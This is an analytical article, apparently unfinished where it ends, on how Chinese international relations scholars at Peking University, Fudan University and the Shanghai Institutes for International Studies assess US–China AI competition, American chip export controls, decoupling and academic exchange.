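# AI and US–China relations in the work of Peking University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies

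## The institutions, the scholars and the dispute they study

Technology became a central dispute between China and the United States in the late 2010s, when Washington began to restrict what American firms could sell to leading Chinese companies. Artificial intelligence soon became a main focus of that dispute because the most capable AI systems depend on advanced chips that American firms design. International relations scholars at Peking University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies research American policy, advise Chinese ministries, meet American counterparts, and write about where the two countries compete in AI and where they might cooperate. Their views differ, and those who work at universities do not necessarily speak for the Chinese government.

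### Peking University

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, PKU) began as a center in 2007 and took its present form in October 2013. It belongs to Peking University's School of International Studies and is separate from the London institute with the same initials. According to the institute's *About IISS*, its researchers carry out projects for the National Social Science Fund and the Ministry of Education. They also advise the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and its International Department, and two military institutions, the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Science. The institute publishes an occasional briefing, an annual *Review of China's International Strategy* in Chinese and English, and a book series. In 2022 it issued a report on the technology rivalry, which it later withdrew. Some of its research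 goes to the authorities, so the published work is only part of what its scholars have to say.

Wang Jisi, the founding president, led the institute from 2013 to 2022 and is now a professor emeritus. He worked as a laborer in the countryside from 1968 to 1978, took a master's degree at Peking University in 1983 and later held visiting posts at Berkeley and Michigan, according to IISS, PKU's *Bio* (2023). He still meets American officials. IISS, PKU's *Communication*, a running list of the institute's events, records a meeting with the deputy head of the US embassy in June 2026. The same list names Yu Tiejun as president in July 2026. Yu, a specialist in international security, is also executive editor-in-chief of the journal *China International Strategy Review*.

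Qi Haotian teaches at the School of International Studies and writes on military AI and the conditions for cooperation. His line of argument is separate from Wang's, but both men are affiliated with the same institute. IISS, PKU's *Resident Fellows* lists Qi among the institute's senior research fellows.

Both contributed to *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy 2024), a volume that came out of two conferences held in Beijing and Washington in 2023. The institute organized the conferences with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the center's Scott Kennedy edited the book. The Henry Luce Foundation gave money to the American side, while the China-United States Exchange Foundation funded Peking University to support the Chinese participants. In the introduction, Kennedy and his co-author Yu reported as many differences of opinion within each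 national group as between the two. Organizers have some interest in describing their meetings as candid, but the remark is still a fair reason to avoid speaking of "the Chinese view".

### Fudan University

Four bodies at Fudan, in Shanghai, produce work on AI and the United States, and their staff overlap a good deal.

The oldest is the Center for American Studies. Xie Xide, a president of Fudan, was its founding director in 1985, and the Ministry of Education made it a key research institute in December 2000. The ministry and the university have financed it since then, according to CAS Fudan, and it has also received American money through a US Agency for International Development program that supports schools and hospitals abroad. The center is now part of the Institute of International Studies, which Fudan set up in November 2000, building on several existing centers. By December 2025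 the institute had 14 research centers and 33 full-time academics, according to IIS Fudan. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has designated the institute a key partner for policy research since 2013.

Wu Xinbo is dean of the institute and director of the Center for American Studies. He edits an annual strategic report on Sino-US relations, and the edition covering 2025 appeared in August 2026. Fudan's scholars of the United States publish the *Fudan American Review* and comment often in the state-run *China Daily* and *Global Times*. Wu has access to senior leaders. In May 2026 he was a guest at the state dinner that Xi Jinping gave for Donald Trump, according to IIS Fudan.

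Zhao Minghao, a professor and the center's deputy director, came to Fudan in 2019 from the in-house think tank of the party's International Department. His profile, IIS Fudan's *ZHAO Minghao* (2014, since updated), says his policy reports have informed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest political body. It also lists research grants from the foreign ministry and the army's Academy of Military Science, and a non-resident fellowship at Wang's institute in Beijing. The fellowship is one link between Fudan and Peking University.

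Cai Cuihong, a professor at the same center, took two degrees in biophysics before a doctorate in international relations. She was publishing on the internet and world politics by 2001, long before AI became a diplomatic subject, and her later books cover US–China cyber politics and global cyber governance. The publication list in IIS Fudan's *蔡翠红* (2022) (the title is her name in Chinese) now runs to August 2026. For 2026 it lists an article in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, another in the academic journal *Social Sciences in China* (《中国社会科学》), and opinion pieces for *China Daily*. These are different kinds of evidence, because a newspaper column for foreign readers leaves out most of the reasoning and has a diplomatic purpose that a theoretical article may lack.

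Cai is also deputy director of the newest of the four bodies, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). It opened on July 26, 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, a large annual meeting in Shanghai. CGAIG says it has strong support from the Shanghai municipal government and that its purpose is research, dialogue and training, with particular attention to developing countries. Its website has interviews and short forum talks as well as longer studies.

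The center's secretariat is at the Fudan Development Institute (FDDI), a university think tank with a broader policy focus. An older FDDI presentation describes a network of Fudan think tanks that also includes the Institute of International Studies. The center and FDDI publish jointly, as with *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 report on trends in AI governance. Its lead author, Yao Xu, holds posts at both.

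### The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies

The Shanghai Institutes (SIIS), founded in 1960, are a think tank under the Shanghai municipal government. According to SIIS's *Introduction*, the foreign ministry accredits them as a policy adviser, and they run a center on cyberspace governance with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body that directs internet policy. They publish the Chinese-language bimonthly *Global Review*, the English-language *China Quarterly of International Strategic Studies*, and occasional papers in both languages. Chen Dongxiao was president in October 2026.

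The main task of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies is to support the decisions of party and government, according to the mission statement printed in their report on international AI rules, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). A further aim is to strengthen China's voice and soft power abroad. The report recommends a path for China to follow, with the United Nations as the main forum, and is best read as policy advice that contains analysis. Much of the writing from Fudan and Peking University also mixes advice with analysis, though the universities publish theory without policy recommendations as well.

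Lu Chuanying, the first author of that report, was then deputy director of the Shanghai Institutes' public policy institute and secretary-general of the cyberspace center. He has since become a professor at Tongji University, also in Shanghai, according to *LU Chuanying*, a profile from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where he is a non-resident fellow. His 2023 writing therefore came from the Shanghai Institutes, but his later writing from Tongji did not. In June 2026 he and Qi each wrote a chapter for *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua report on AI in the two countries.

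Feng Shuai, who also co-wrote the 2023 report, was deputy director of the Shanghai Institutes' Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies by May 2026. *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*, a forum talk on military threats and great-power competition, lists that post (Feng, 2026). Su Liuqiang, a research fellow in the same institute, approaches the subject through American domestic politics. SIIS's profile, *Su Liuqiang*, lists economic interest groups in the United States as a specialty, which is relevant because American chip companies have billions of dollars at stake in the dispute.

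### Why chips matter

A large AI model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts repeatedly while processing text, images or other data. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication, and much of it can run at the same time. Ordinary processors are poor at doing so many calculations at once. An advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or a chip in Huawei's Ascend series, performs thousands of them in parallel and moves data quickly between its memory and its processing units. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers, and the resulting processing power is called "compute".

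A rough calculation shows what is at stake. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a fragment of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days. With chips a quarter as fast, the same number would take about 70 days, or the developer could use 40,000 of them and pay for the extra electricity and networking. So a developer without the best chips can still train the model, but at a higher price. After training, every answer the model gives a user also takes computing power.

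Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs its products in the United States, but the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the specialized memory comes from South Korea. Many stages of this chain depend on American software and equipment, which gives Washington some control over chips that never pass through the United States.

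### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of listed goods, software or technology to foreign buyers or requires a license for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces most of the American controls that matter for AI. It can require a license to ship products with certain technical properties, such as chips above a certain processing speed, to a given country. The bureau reviews license applications under a stated policy, which may be a "presumption of denial" or a case-by-case decision. A control can therefore amount to a ban, a delay or a condition on the sale, and officials can greatly change its effect by changing the review policy alone.

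The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies, research institutes and individuals that the American government regards as a risk to its security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed party goods, software or technology covered by the regulations needs a license, often even for ordinary products that would not otherwise need one. Listing does not freeze a company's assets or, by itself, stop Americans from buying its products.

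The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. It can cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer.

The main American measures since 2018 are these:

- **August 2018:** The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for its controls and told the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies.
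- **May 2019:** The department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List.
- **May and August 2020:** It extended the Huawei restrictions to foreign-made chips produced with American technology.
- **December 2020:** It listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.
- **October 2022:** It required licenses for sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
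- **October 2023:** It changed the technical thresholds, which brought in the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market under the earlier rule.
- **December 2024:** It added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and listed 140 more entities.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May.
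- **April 2025:** The government required a license for Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses.
- **September 2025:** The department extended the Entity List to companies in which listed parties own at least half. In November it suspended that rule for a year.
- **January 2026:** It moved sales of the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.

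Chinese writers usually tell this history as one continuous campaign. An August 2026 interview with Cai on the Chinese news site Guancha opens that way. The introduction to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) treats the Huawei listing as the emblematic early case, then turns to the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence", a phrase for strict controls on a small set of technologies. It adds that the second Trump administration has reportedly weighed a ban on Chinese large models. Such a ban would be a different kind of measure, because it would keep Chinese products out of the United States instead of keeping American ones from China. The list above also includes a withdrawal, a suspension and a relaxation, which writers who describe steadily rising pressure have to explain.

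### Where the scholars part

The size of the United States' lead is still in dispute, as is the way to measure it. In May 2026, Cai wrote in *Shared safety responsibility* that the United States still held a comparative advantage in multiple fields. A lead in chips does not necessarily mean an equal lead in models or industrial use. The size of the gap affects how much China would lose if the two countries' technology sectors separated.

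The scholars also disagree about the effects of the controls. The restrictions may slow Chinese AI, or they may push Chinese firms to build what they can no longer buy, and which effect is stronger could change over time. An older argument about dependence underlies this disagreement. Two countries that need each other's chips, minerals, markets and researchers have a reason to avoid a rupture, but each can also use the other's dependence to coerce it.

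The scholars also differ on which agreements are possible while the rivalry lasts. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, noted in September that the two governments had last held official AI talks in May 2024 and had agreed in May 2026 to open a new round. Zhao (2026), in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, favors gradual dialogue in separate modules. Others want a broader political settlement, think that what the two sides can agree on depends on the type of risk, or doubt that international rules can make much progress while the great powers compete.

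## The American lead and the cost of separation: Wang Jisi's group at Peking University

Wang Jisi and his colleagues tried to measure the American lead, field by field, in a report of January 30, 2022. According to Asia Times, Wang planned the study, and five other researchers and doctoral students at the Institute of International and Strategic Studies carried it out. They found the United States ahead in most of the areas they examined. They concluded that decoupling (cutting trade, investment, research and supply links between the Chinese and American technology sectors) would hurt both countries, and probably China more.

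The Chinese text disappeared from the web within days, but Wang published an English summary under his own name a year later. *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang 2023) kept the structure of the original study and almost all of its conclusions.

### Three fields compared

By 2022 China was already level with the United States, or ahead of it, on some counts of papers, patents and researchers. The team thought such counts gave an incomplete picture. The United States still did better on measures of quality, and innovation also depends on policy, production and the use that industry makes of research. So they took three fields that matter to both national security and trade: information technology, AI and aerospace. In each they compared technical strength, security disputes, talent, influence over technical standards and the extent of decoupling. Outside AI, Wang's summary gives these findings:

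| | Information technology | Aerospace |
|---|---|---|
| Technical strength | The United States leads in chips overall, although it depends on foreign factories to make them. China has firms in every part of the chip industry but needs foreign lithography equipment. It has a head start in 5G but buys the high-end parts abroad. American firms are far ahead in operating systems and design software. | The United States leads by a wide margin in launch, crewed flight, satellite navigation and deep-space exploration. In aircraft engines, avionics and materials, China is in a second tier with Russia, Britain and France. |
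| Security | Friction over networks and data is growing. Chinese civilian networks run a high risk of cyberattack and of a technological blockade. | The two militaries compete over engines, missiles, missile defense and hypersonic weapons, and in space over anti-satellite weapons. |
| Talent | China is short of high-end and interdisciplinary specialists. | American universities lead in astronomy and space science. China has some strength in engineering, where the state concentrates its money. |
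| Standards | Chinese firms have a real say over 5G but very little over storage, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. | The United States has great influence over civil aviation standards. The Chinese drone maker DJI may come to shape the rules of its own industry. |
| Decoupling | American sanctions have hurt Huawei and also disturbed the business of Chinese firms outside the sanctions. | The two space programs have largely separated already. Chinese civil aviation still buys Western aircraft and core parts. |

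The aerospace findings give a rough idea of what separation might do in other fields. The Wolf Amendment, an American law, has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, but Wang thought China might still build a largely independent system for space and military aviation. He saw no comparable independence in civil aviation, which follows the market. A government that wants to be self-sufficient can accept an inferior or more expensive product for years, but an airline usually can't. AI has both government and commercial customers, so the aerospace case does not settle what would happen to it.

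Wang concluded that, across the three fields, China trailed the United States in most areas, matched it in a few and led in very few. He expected China to draw level or pull ahead in more areas, but thought all-round superiority would be very difficult to achieve. He also thought China could be catching up in some subsectors while keeping pace or falling behind in others.

### The findings on AI

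Wang described the two countries as closely matched in how many AI papers they published and how often those papers were cited, but he gave the United States a clear advantage in original work that opens new lines of inquiry. AI was one of China's better research fields. Asia Times reported that, across the sciences as a whole, the team found China had caught up in the number of papers but lagged well behind in citations and originality.

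Wang wrote that the United States had invented core technologies such as AI chips and machine learning, and that this gave it an advantage in algorithms and computing power. A few lines later, he wrote that open-source software had left only limited gaps, each less than a full generation, in software, modeling and algorithms. The two statements are consistent if the first is about who invents the methods and the second is about who can use them. American researchers develop more of the methods, but once they publish the code, a laboratory in Beijing can run it the same week, although it cannot obtain chips that way.

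China led in face recognition, speech recognition, computer vision and diagnostic imaging, which Wang put down to its enormous stock of data. American developers had done more with machine learning in drug research and biosynthesis, and the American military was ahead in using AI for weapons, intelligence work and operational decisions. The list is now dated, as ChatGPT came out ten months after the original report and the summary does not mention general-purpose language models.

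The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?*, a review of the report, called its division of strengths a common assessment that had changed little since 2017. In that assessment, the American strengths were computing power and algorithms, and the Chinese strengths were data and facial and speech recognition. It was unusual, however, for a prominent Chinese institute to describe China's weaknesses so plainly.

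Wang accused the United States of opposing any Chinese proposal on AI standards and of building an alliance of democracies to restrict Chinese AI abroad. He also wrote that Chinese agencies coordinated poorly, so Chinese representatives took different positions and showed different degrees of interest from one international body to another.

Wang's group found that China had begun to offer AI as an undergraduate major only in 2018 and had no complete system for training specialists. China produced a large share of the world's promising AI undergraduates, but most of the best who completed their education in the United States then took jobs there. Wang attributed this to the United States' open universities and laboratories and its long history of taking in immigrants.

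Asia Times took the figures from the Chinese report. Of China's top AI students, 34 percent stayed in China and 56 percent went to the United States. Of the Chinese students who studied AI in the United States, 88 percent remained and 10 percent returned. The two groups may not match exactly, but if they do, roughly half of the top students (0.56 × 0.88 ≈ 0.49) ended up working in the United States, and roughly 6 percent went there and came back. The staying rate is in line with other evidence. In the volume on scholarly exchange that Kennedy edited, the Stanford economist Scott Rozelle cites a Chinese study of people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2004 and 2006. Ten years later, as many as 90 percent of the Chinese graduates were still in the United States.

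Training more doctoral students would not by itself make up for this loss. The team expected China to have twice as many doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States by 2025, but also expected many of the graduates to leave.

### Why China would lose more

The sentence that made the headlines was cautious. In Lo's translation in *Tech war*, both countries would lose technologically and industrially, "and it appears that it would cost China more." Wang's English summary does not estimate the losses in money or output, so the claim is about which country depends more on the other.

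The table shows most of the team's reasoning. China bought lithography equipment, high-end 5G components, design software and aircraft parts that it could not soon replace. It also lost many of its best graduates to the United States. According to Asia Times, the team expected Washington to organize other suppliers into an alliance that would include the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, making it harder for China to buy from them instead. The United States would lose sales and cooperation, but it would keep the core technology and the allies who made the rest.

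The team thought Washington had not yet decided how far to separate from China. They wrote that it had reached some agreement on semiconductor manufacturing and AI, and they expected the industries still linked to be those with low technology or low added value. By January 2023 Wang was predicting that Washington would combine "precision decoupling" with "precision coupling". Under the first, the United States and its allies would hold back the core technologies that China badly needed and could not make for itself. Under the second, Washington would relax controls on simple goods, and on industries where the two countries were roughly equal and a ban would achieve little. Elsewhere in the summary he noted that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, had proposed targeted disengagement from China, with options such as more precise export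 controls, investment scrutiny and less reliance on Chinese technology.

Finally, Wang argued that American firms would stop selling the most advanced products and Chinese firms would respond by working to do without American products in general. Together, these efforts could produce "two-way decoupling", a trend he called apparently unstoppable. He did not explain why China would replace goods it could still buy, but the obvious reason is that a supplier who has cut off one product may later cut off another. On this account, even precise controls soon affect trade in other goods, because China responds to the threat of further bans as well as to the existing ones.

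In an article from the same month as the Chinese report, Wang argued that the two countries could keep up a "hot peace", with heated exchanges but no escalation, and noted that most businesses were not embracing decoupling (South China Morning Post, *China, US tensions unlikely to ease*, 2022). The forecast therefore depends on governments overriding their own firms. They have done so unevenly. In January 2026, Washington decided to consider sales of the H200 chip case by case, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of withholding what China needs most.

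The China Project's reviewer thought the study accurate on the whole but possibly too gloomy, and said it left out too much. Chip firms everywhere depend on foreign suppliers and need working markets, courts and patent protection. A comparison of two national totals leaves these factors out. This omission affects the claim about losses, because an American ban that relies on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies costs those companies money, and their governments may not support it forever.

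### The report's removal

Accounts differ on how long the report stayed online. The institute posted the 7,600-character report on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing service, on Sunday, January 30, and Chinese media and analysts shared it. Foreign coverage followed, including Li (2022), *Beijing risks losing tech war with Washington*, which was published by Tuesday. Asia Times reported that the text was removed from the institute's website on Thursday, February 3, after outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had written about it. On Friday, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing, the WeChat link led to a message that the author had deleted the post, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The China Project, however, wrote that the paper was gone after less than a day.

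The Thursday and Friday accounts are compatible, because they concern different copies and a deletion notice seen on Friday could have been there for some time. The China Project's version would fit only if the WeChat post disappeared much earlier than the website copy. About four days is the better-supported figure for the website, because Asia Times gives a day and the events that led up to it.

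The institute gave no reason and did not immediately answer questions the *Post* sent during the Lunar New Year holiday. If the WeChat notice was accurate, whoever ran the account took the post down, though someone else may have asked them to.

Everything beyond this is inference. Commentators told Asia Times that Beijing did not want publications predicting a Chinese defeat in a technology war. They also said that such academic reports did not usually need clearance from the party's Publicity Department, which would explain how this one was published. The China Project guessed that officials had found the report too negative. It added that doubts about whether China could find its own technological path might have called national innovation plans into question.

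Wang's later summary, which is on a Peking University website, is some further evidence. It repeats the comparison of the two countries, including the unflattering parts, so the weaknesses could be mentioned, at least in English. But it omits the statement that China would lose more and the percentages of students who stay in the United States. Those may have been the sensitive parts, or they may have been left out for more ordinary reasons, such as length.

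### The case for keeping scientific exchange open

The 2022 report ended by recommending that China keep encouraging academic exchange and technological cooperation with other countries, invest more in research and retain its skilled people. Such openness makes it harder to retain people, since the students who left for good had gone abroad through it. Wang's group preferred to accept the losses. A country that is behind in original research benefits a good deal from contact with the people doing it, even if most of its students never come home.

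Wang followed this advice himself. In 2022, while the pandemic still made travel difficult, he and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies visited each other's capitals. In *Between Trust and Tension*, Wang (2025) told an audience of younger scholars that officers at JFK airport in New York kept him waiting for about five hours and asked whom he was going to meet. When he mentioned Henry Kissinger, the officer did not seem to know the name. The visits led to the 2023 conferences and the March 2024 volume of essays.

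American officials have a serious objection to such contacts, because they increasingly regard academic collaboration as a weak point in national security. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against suspected theft of trade secrets and intellectual property. AI makes the worry more acute because export controls on chips do not stop researchers from taking knowledge home, and much of that knowledge has military uses. The same concern may apply even to safety research. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who favors such exchanges, wrote in Kennedy's volume that the line between making AI safer and making it more capable could blur, and that some of the research might then have to be kept private again.

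Jie Dalei of Peking University answered that exchange is itself good for national security, because a government needs to understand its rival whatever strategy it adopts, and misreadings are harmful. One of Jie's examples is a remark by Xi Jinping in 2013 that political differences over Taiwan could not pass down "from generation to generation". American analysts often took this to imply a deadline for settling the matter, but Jie read it as a restatement of existing policy. Kennedy argued that when officials try to prevent damaging exchanges, they seldom count the useful ones they also prevent. He proposed "calibrated coupling", in which each side weighs the benefits of a contact as well as its dangers.

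Some of those benefits are measurable. Rozelle cites a study of the investigations into hundreds of scientists that the US National Institutes of Health began in 2018. Afterwards, researchers in the United States with collaborators in China published 1.9 percent less than those with collaborators in other countries, and their citation rate fell by 7.1 percent. These figures cover medicine and biology, and the effect on AI research could be smaller or larger.

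The argument from talent is stronger, and it follows from Wang's findings. If most Chinese AI graduates stay in the United States, American universities are drawing talent away from China, and a policy that drives those graduates out returns some of it. This seems to be happening. The *Post* reported a large outflow of US-trained Chinese scientists in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen 2026). The number of Chinese students in the United States fell 29 percent, from 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25. Fewer than 2,000 Americans now study in China, down from about 11,000 in 2019. The figures cover all subjects, so they don't show how many AI specialists have gone home, but the 88 percent in the 2022 report is probably out of date.

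Beijing has also put up obstacles. Yu Tiejun wrote in the 2024 volume that both countries had fallen into "over-securitization", treating ordinary economic and academic business as a matter of national security. China's official concept of national security now covers 20 areas, including AI and data. Yu objected partly as a scholar, because a field that includes everything has no distinct subject to study. In the same volume, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston warned that under China's revised anti-espionage law, gathering almost any unwelcome information could count as spying. American scholars therefore have good reason to be nervous about fieldwork in China.

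Lei Shaohua, also of Peking University, argued for academic cooperation on AI in particular. He agreed with Wang about the hardware, citing Nvidia's dominance in chips, and feared that without dialogue the world would split into two digital systems. He proposed that scholars begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as general principles, and move on to law, ethics and technical standards. Both governments, he wrote, would have to promise visas, freedom of travel and freedom of speech. His claim that AI governance has relatively low political and military sensitivity is hard to believe, because he opens the same chapter with AI-guided drones in Ukraine and calls high technology non-negotiable for Washington. His plan to start with the least sensitive subjects makes more sense as a way to work around AI's sensitivity.

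Much of the existing contact runs through a few institutions. Qi Haotian mapped the joint events and projects on AI governance from 2013 to 2023 and counted the links between the participating organizations. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had the most, with 33. Wang's institute had only 17, but it puts people in touch who would otherwise not meet. It came second on "betweenness", a measure of how often an institution lies on the shortest route between two others.

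Qi's third ranking, of closeness to the center of the network, appears to be reversed. Tsinghua's center scores 47, which would be its total number of steps if it reached 33 institutions in one step each and seven more in two. A low score would then mean a central position. A Harvard center and the Council on Foreign Relations have the highest score, 98, which Qi took as a sign of closeness, but they are probably the most remote. The other two rankings do not depend on this score.

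Zhao Minghao of Fudan and Chen Yutong, a graduate student there, did more to address the security objection in a paper published on July 15, 2026, in the English-language journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They argued that scientific ties can steady the relationship, but that it is too simple to treat those ties as a choice between competition and cooperation. They proposed continuous contact between the two governments, clearly defined boundaries between security and development, and collaboration in a narrower range of subjects.

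This is a considerable retreat from the open exchange that Wang's team had recommended, since it would keep some research separate. It may also be the only version with a chance of being accepted in Washington. The boundary is hard to draw in AI because hospitals and armies can use the same training method. A rule that excluded everything with a possible military use would exclude most of the field. Without an agreed list, though, scientists can't know in advance which projects will lead to an investigation.

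Wang has become less hopeful about what contact can achieve. At a University of Hong Kong event in December 2025, covered in The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025), he said that better understanding would not necessarily bring more respect or less competition. He pointed to Rush Doshi and Michael Pillsbury, two Americans who have studied China closely and concluded that it means to displace the United States. He still wanted more dialogue and "quality exchanges". His doubts seem to weaken the hope that exchange will restore trust, but they don't undermine Jie's argument, since correcting a mistranslation doesn't require either side to like the other.

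### Wang and Yu on technology since 2025

Wang's view of the overall balance has changed little. According to a summary of a 2025 interview in *Trump and US Foreign Policy*, reposted by csloh, he said that American soft power is in long-term decline while its hard power continues to grow. He thought the United States and China had equal long-term growth potential and saw no fundamental change in the balance between them. In December he said that American policy was still to contain China, economically as well as geopolitically, and noted that Taiwan is important to the United States as a chipmaker. He does not revisit the AI findings one by one in these remarks, so it is hard to tell which of them he would now revise.

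Political constraints may explain the generality. In his chapter of the 2024 volume, Wang wrote that the reshaping of official ideology might leave Chinese specialists less room to evaluate Beijing's foreign policy, especially toward the United States. He added that mainland scholars are very careful about what they publish abroad.

*The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a March commentary in Caixin Global, still puts the United States ahead in talent, core technology and computing capacity, where it has 75 percent to China's 15 percent. It gives China the advantage in electricity, rare earths and large-scale application. This is close to Wang's 2022 assessment, which has dated most on models. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a *China Daily* commentary reposted in August by Tsinghua's center, CISS, cites DeepSeek and the open-weight model Kimi K3 as reasons for a growing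 perception that China is no longer merely catching up. Wang had seen no generational gap in modeling even before these systems existed, so his finding on algorithms has held up better than his overall verdict that China mostly follows.

Yu's view of decoupling is more hopeful than that of Wang, the founder of his institute, who in 2023 called the trend toward separation unstoppable. After the two presidents described their relationship in 2026 as one of "constructive strategic stability", Yu and Fudan's Wu Xinbo called the phrase an important step toward steadier long-term relations, the news site J-Stories reported. They took it as a shift away from the emphasis on "decoupling" and "de-risking". Yu was talking about the direction of policy, and the phrase does not by itself restore supply links or canceled exchanges.

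## Export controls as a form of war: the Fudan account of American policy

Cai Cuihong has described American policy in much darker terms than Yu and Wu did in 2026. In *Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China*, a 2025 article in the Chinese journal 《战略决策研究》, Cai and Wang Biye, a master's student at Fudan, argued that Washington now conducts technology policy by the logic of war. Chinese scholars had talked of a "tech war" for years, but Cai and Wang thought few had applied theories of war to it. They set out to classify visa rules, investment reviews and chip bans by the strategies that military theorists distinguish.

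### Fear of losing primacy

Cai and her co-author explain Washington's motive with power transition theory, which holds that major wars are most likely when a rising state draws close to the leading one. Many theorists expect the rising state to attack because it is dissatisfied with its place. Others, notably Robert Gilpin, point out that the leading state may strike first, while it still has the advantage. They read American technology policy as a preventive war fought without weapons, which Washington started out of panic at the thought of losing its primacy.

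Their figures show China catching up with the United States. Its economy grew from 40 percent of the size of the American one in 2010 to 64 percent in 2023. Over the same years, its annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to 1.68 million, while the American total rose from 490,000 to 598,000. Both comparisons have weaknesses. At market exchange rates, the Chinese economy had reached about three-quarters of the size of the American one in 2021, so by 2023 the gap was widening again. Wang Jisi's team had also warned that counts of patents and papers gave an incomplete picture. But the argument requires only that the American government feared decline, whether or not it was happening.

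Yu Tiejun also sees such a fear in Washington but thinks it is misplaced. He told a forum in Singapore in September that the United States had many opportunities in technological innovation and should compete with more confidence (Ang, 2026, *The U.S. should be ‘more confident’ and less worried about losing ground*).

Cai and Wang Biye treated technology as central because early leads in it tend to grow. A country ahead in AI can use it to speed up research in other fields and so extend its lead. They thought new technology was shifting power toward China in economic production, military force and the writing of technical standards. Standards matter because whoever sets them early can lock latecomers into a design and charge them for the patents.

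### Building up at home

The defensive half of the strategy is what most governments would call innovation policy. Cai and Wang Biye grouped it under planning, people and money. The first Trump administration picked AI, advanced manufacturing, quantum science and 5G as industries of the future, and Biden kept the list. Both administrations promoted scientific education, and Biden eased immigration for foreign specialists, which Cai and Wang saw as taking talent from other countries. Subsidies and tax credits attracted private investment. According to White House figures they cited, companies committed about $449 billion to semiconductors and electronics during Biden's term.

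The comparison with war is weakest where it includes public support for research. China subsidizes the same industries, and the paper ends by urging Beijing to do more for innovation in core technologies. If such support is an act of war, China has been at war for years too. Only the attempt to hold another country back needs a special explanation.

### Four strategies from the theory of war

For the offensive half, Cai and Wang Biye drew on Robert Pape's study of strategic bombing and Thomas Schelling's work on threats. They set aside decapitation, meaning strikes on the enemy's leaders, and intimidation, because states seldom use either in technological competition. They kept these four:

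| Strategy | Meaning in war | American measures they place under it |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Steadily draining the opponent's resources until it is less able to fight | Closer review of Chinese investment in the United States; limits on American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology; visa restrictions; the China Initiative |
| Denial | Weakening the opponent's fighting strength directly, so that it cannot attack | Export controls on chips and related technology; the Entity List and other blacklists |
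| Punishment | Striking important targets to cause pain and weaken the will to fight | Exclusion from the American market: regulators refused China Mobile a license after eight years, withdrew those of three other carriers and barred new equipment from Huawei, ZTE and others |
| Risk | Threatening or creating a situation that may escalate out of control, to force a compromise | Technology alliances that isolate China: working groups with Japan, India and Australia; the AUKUS pact with Britain and Australia; a chip group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; partnerships on critical minerals |

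Attrition is slow because the loss of foreign money, training and colleagues affects a country over years. Denial, which includes the chip controls at the center of the AI dispute, more quickly limits what a laboratory can build. The authors' main example of punishment is Huawei, whose revenue in the Americas fell from 52.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.4 billion in 2023.

Pape and Schelling were writing mainly about coercion, in which one side hurts another, or threatens to, until it gives in to a demand. Cai and Wang Biye name no Chinese concession that would end the American controls, and there may not be one if Washington's aim is to keep China behind. Attrition and denial still fit American policy, because they reduce the opponent's capabilities whether or not it gives in. Punishment and risk fit less well. Nobody offered to restore Huawei's lost sales in return for a specific concession,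 and a working group on minerals poses little risk of uncontrolled escalation.

The authors expected the United States to suffer as well. They cited Clausewitz for the idea that a state wears itself down by fighting a war that goes against its own long-term interest, and they predicted high costs, lost markets for American firms and faster Chinese innovation. Their figure for the net inflow of researchers to the United States in 2018, 4.4 million, is more than the number who work there, so the units must be wrong, but their broader point about talent doesn't depend on it.

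### Three administrations and a growing yard

When Cai spoke to Guancha in August 2026, she gave a more historical account and talked mostly about competition. She divided American policy into three stages, one for each presidential term since 2017.

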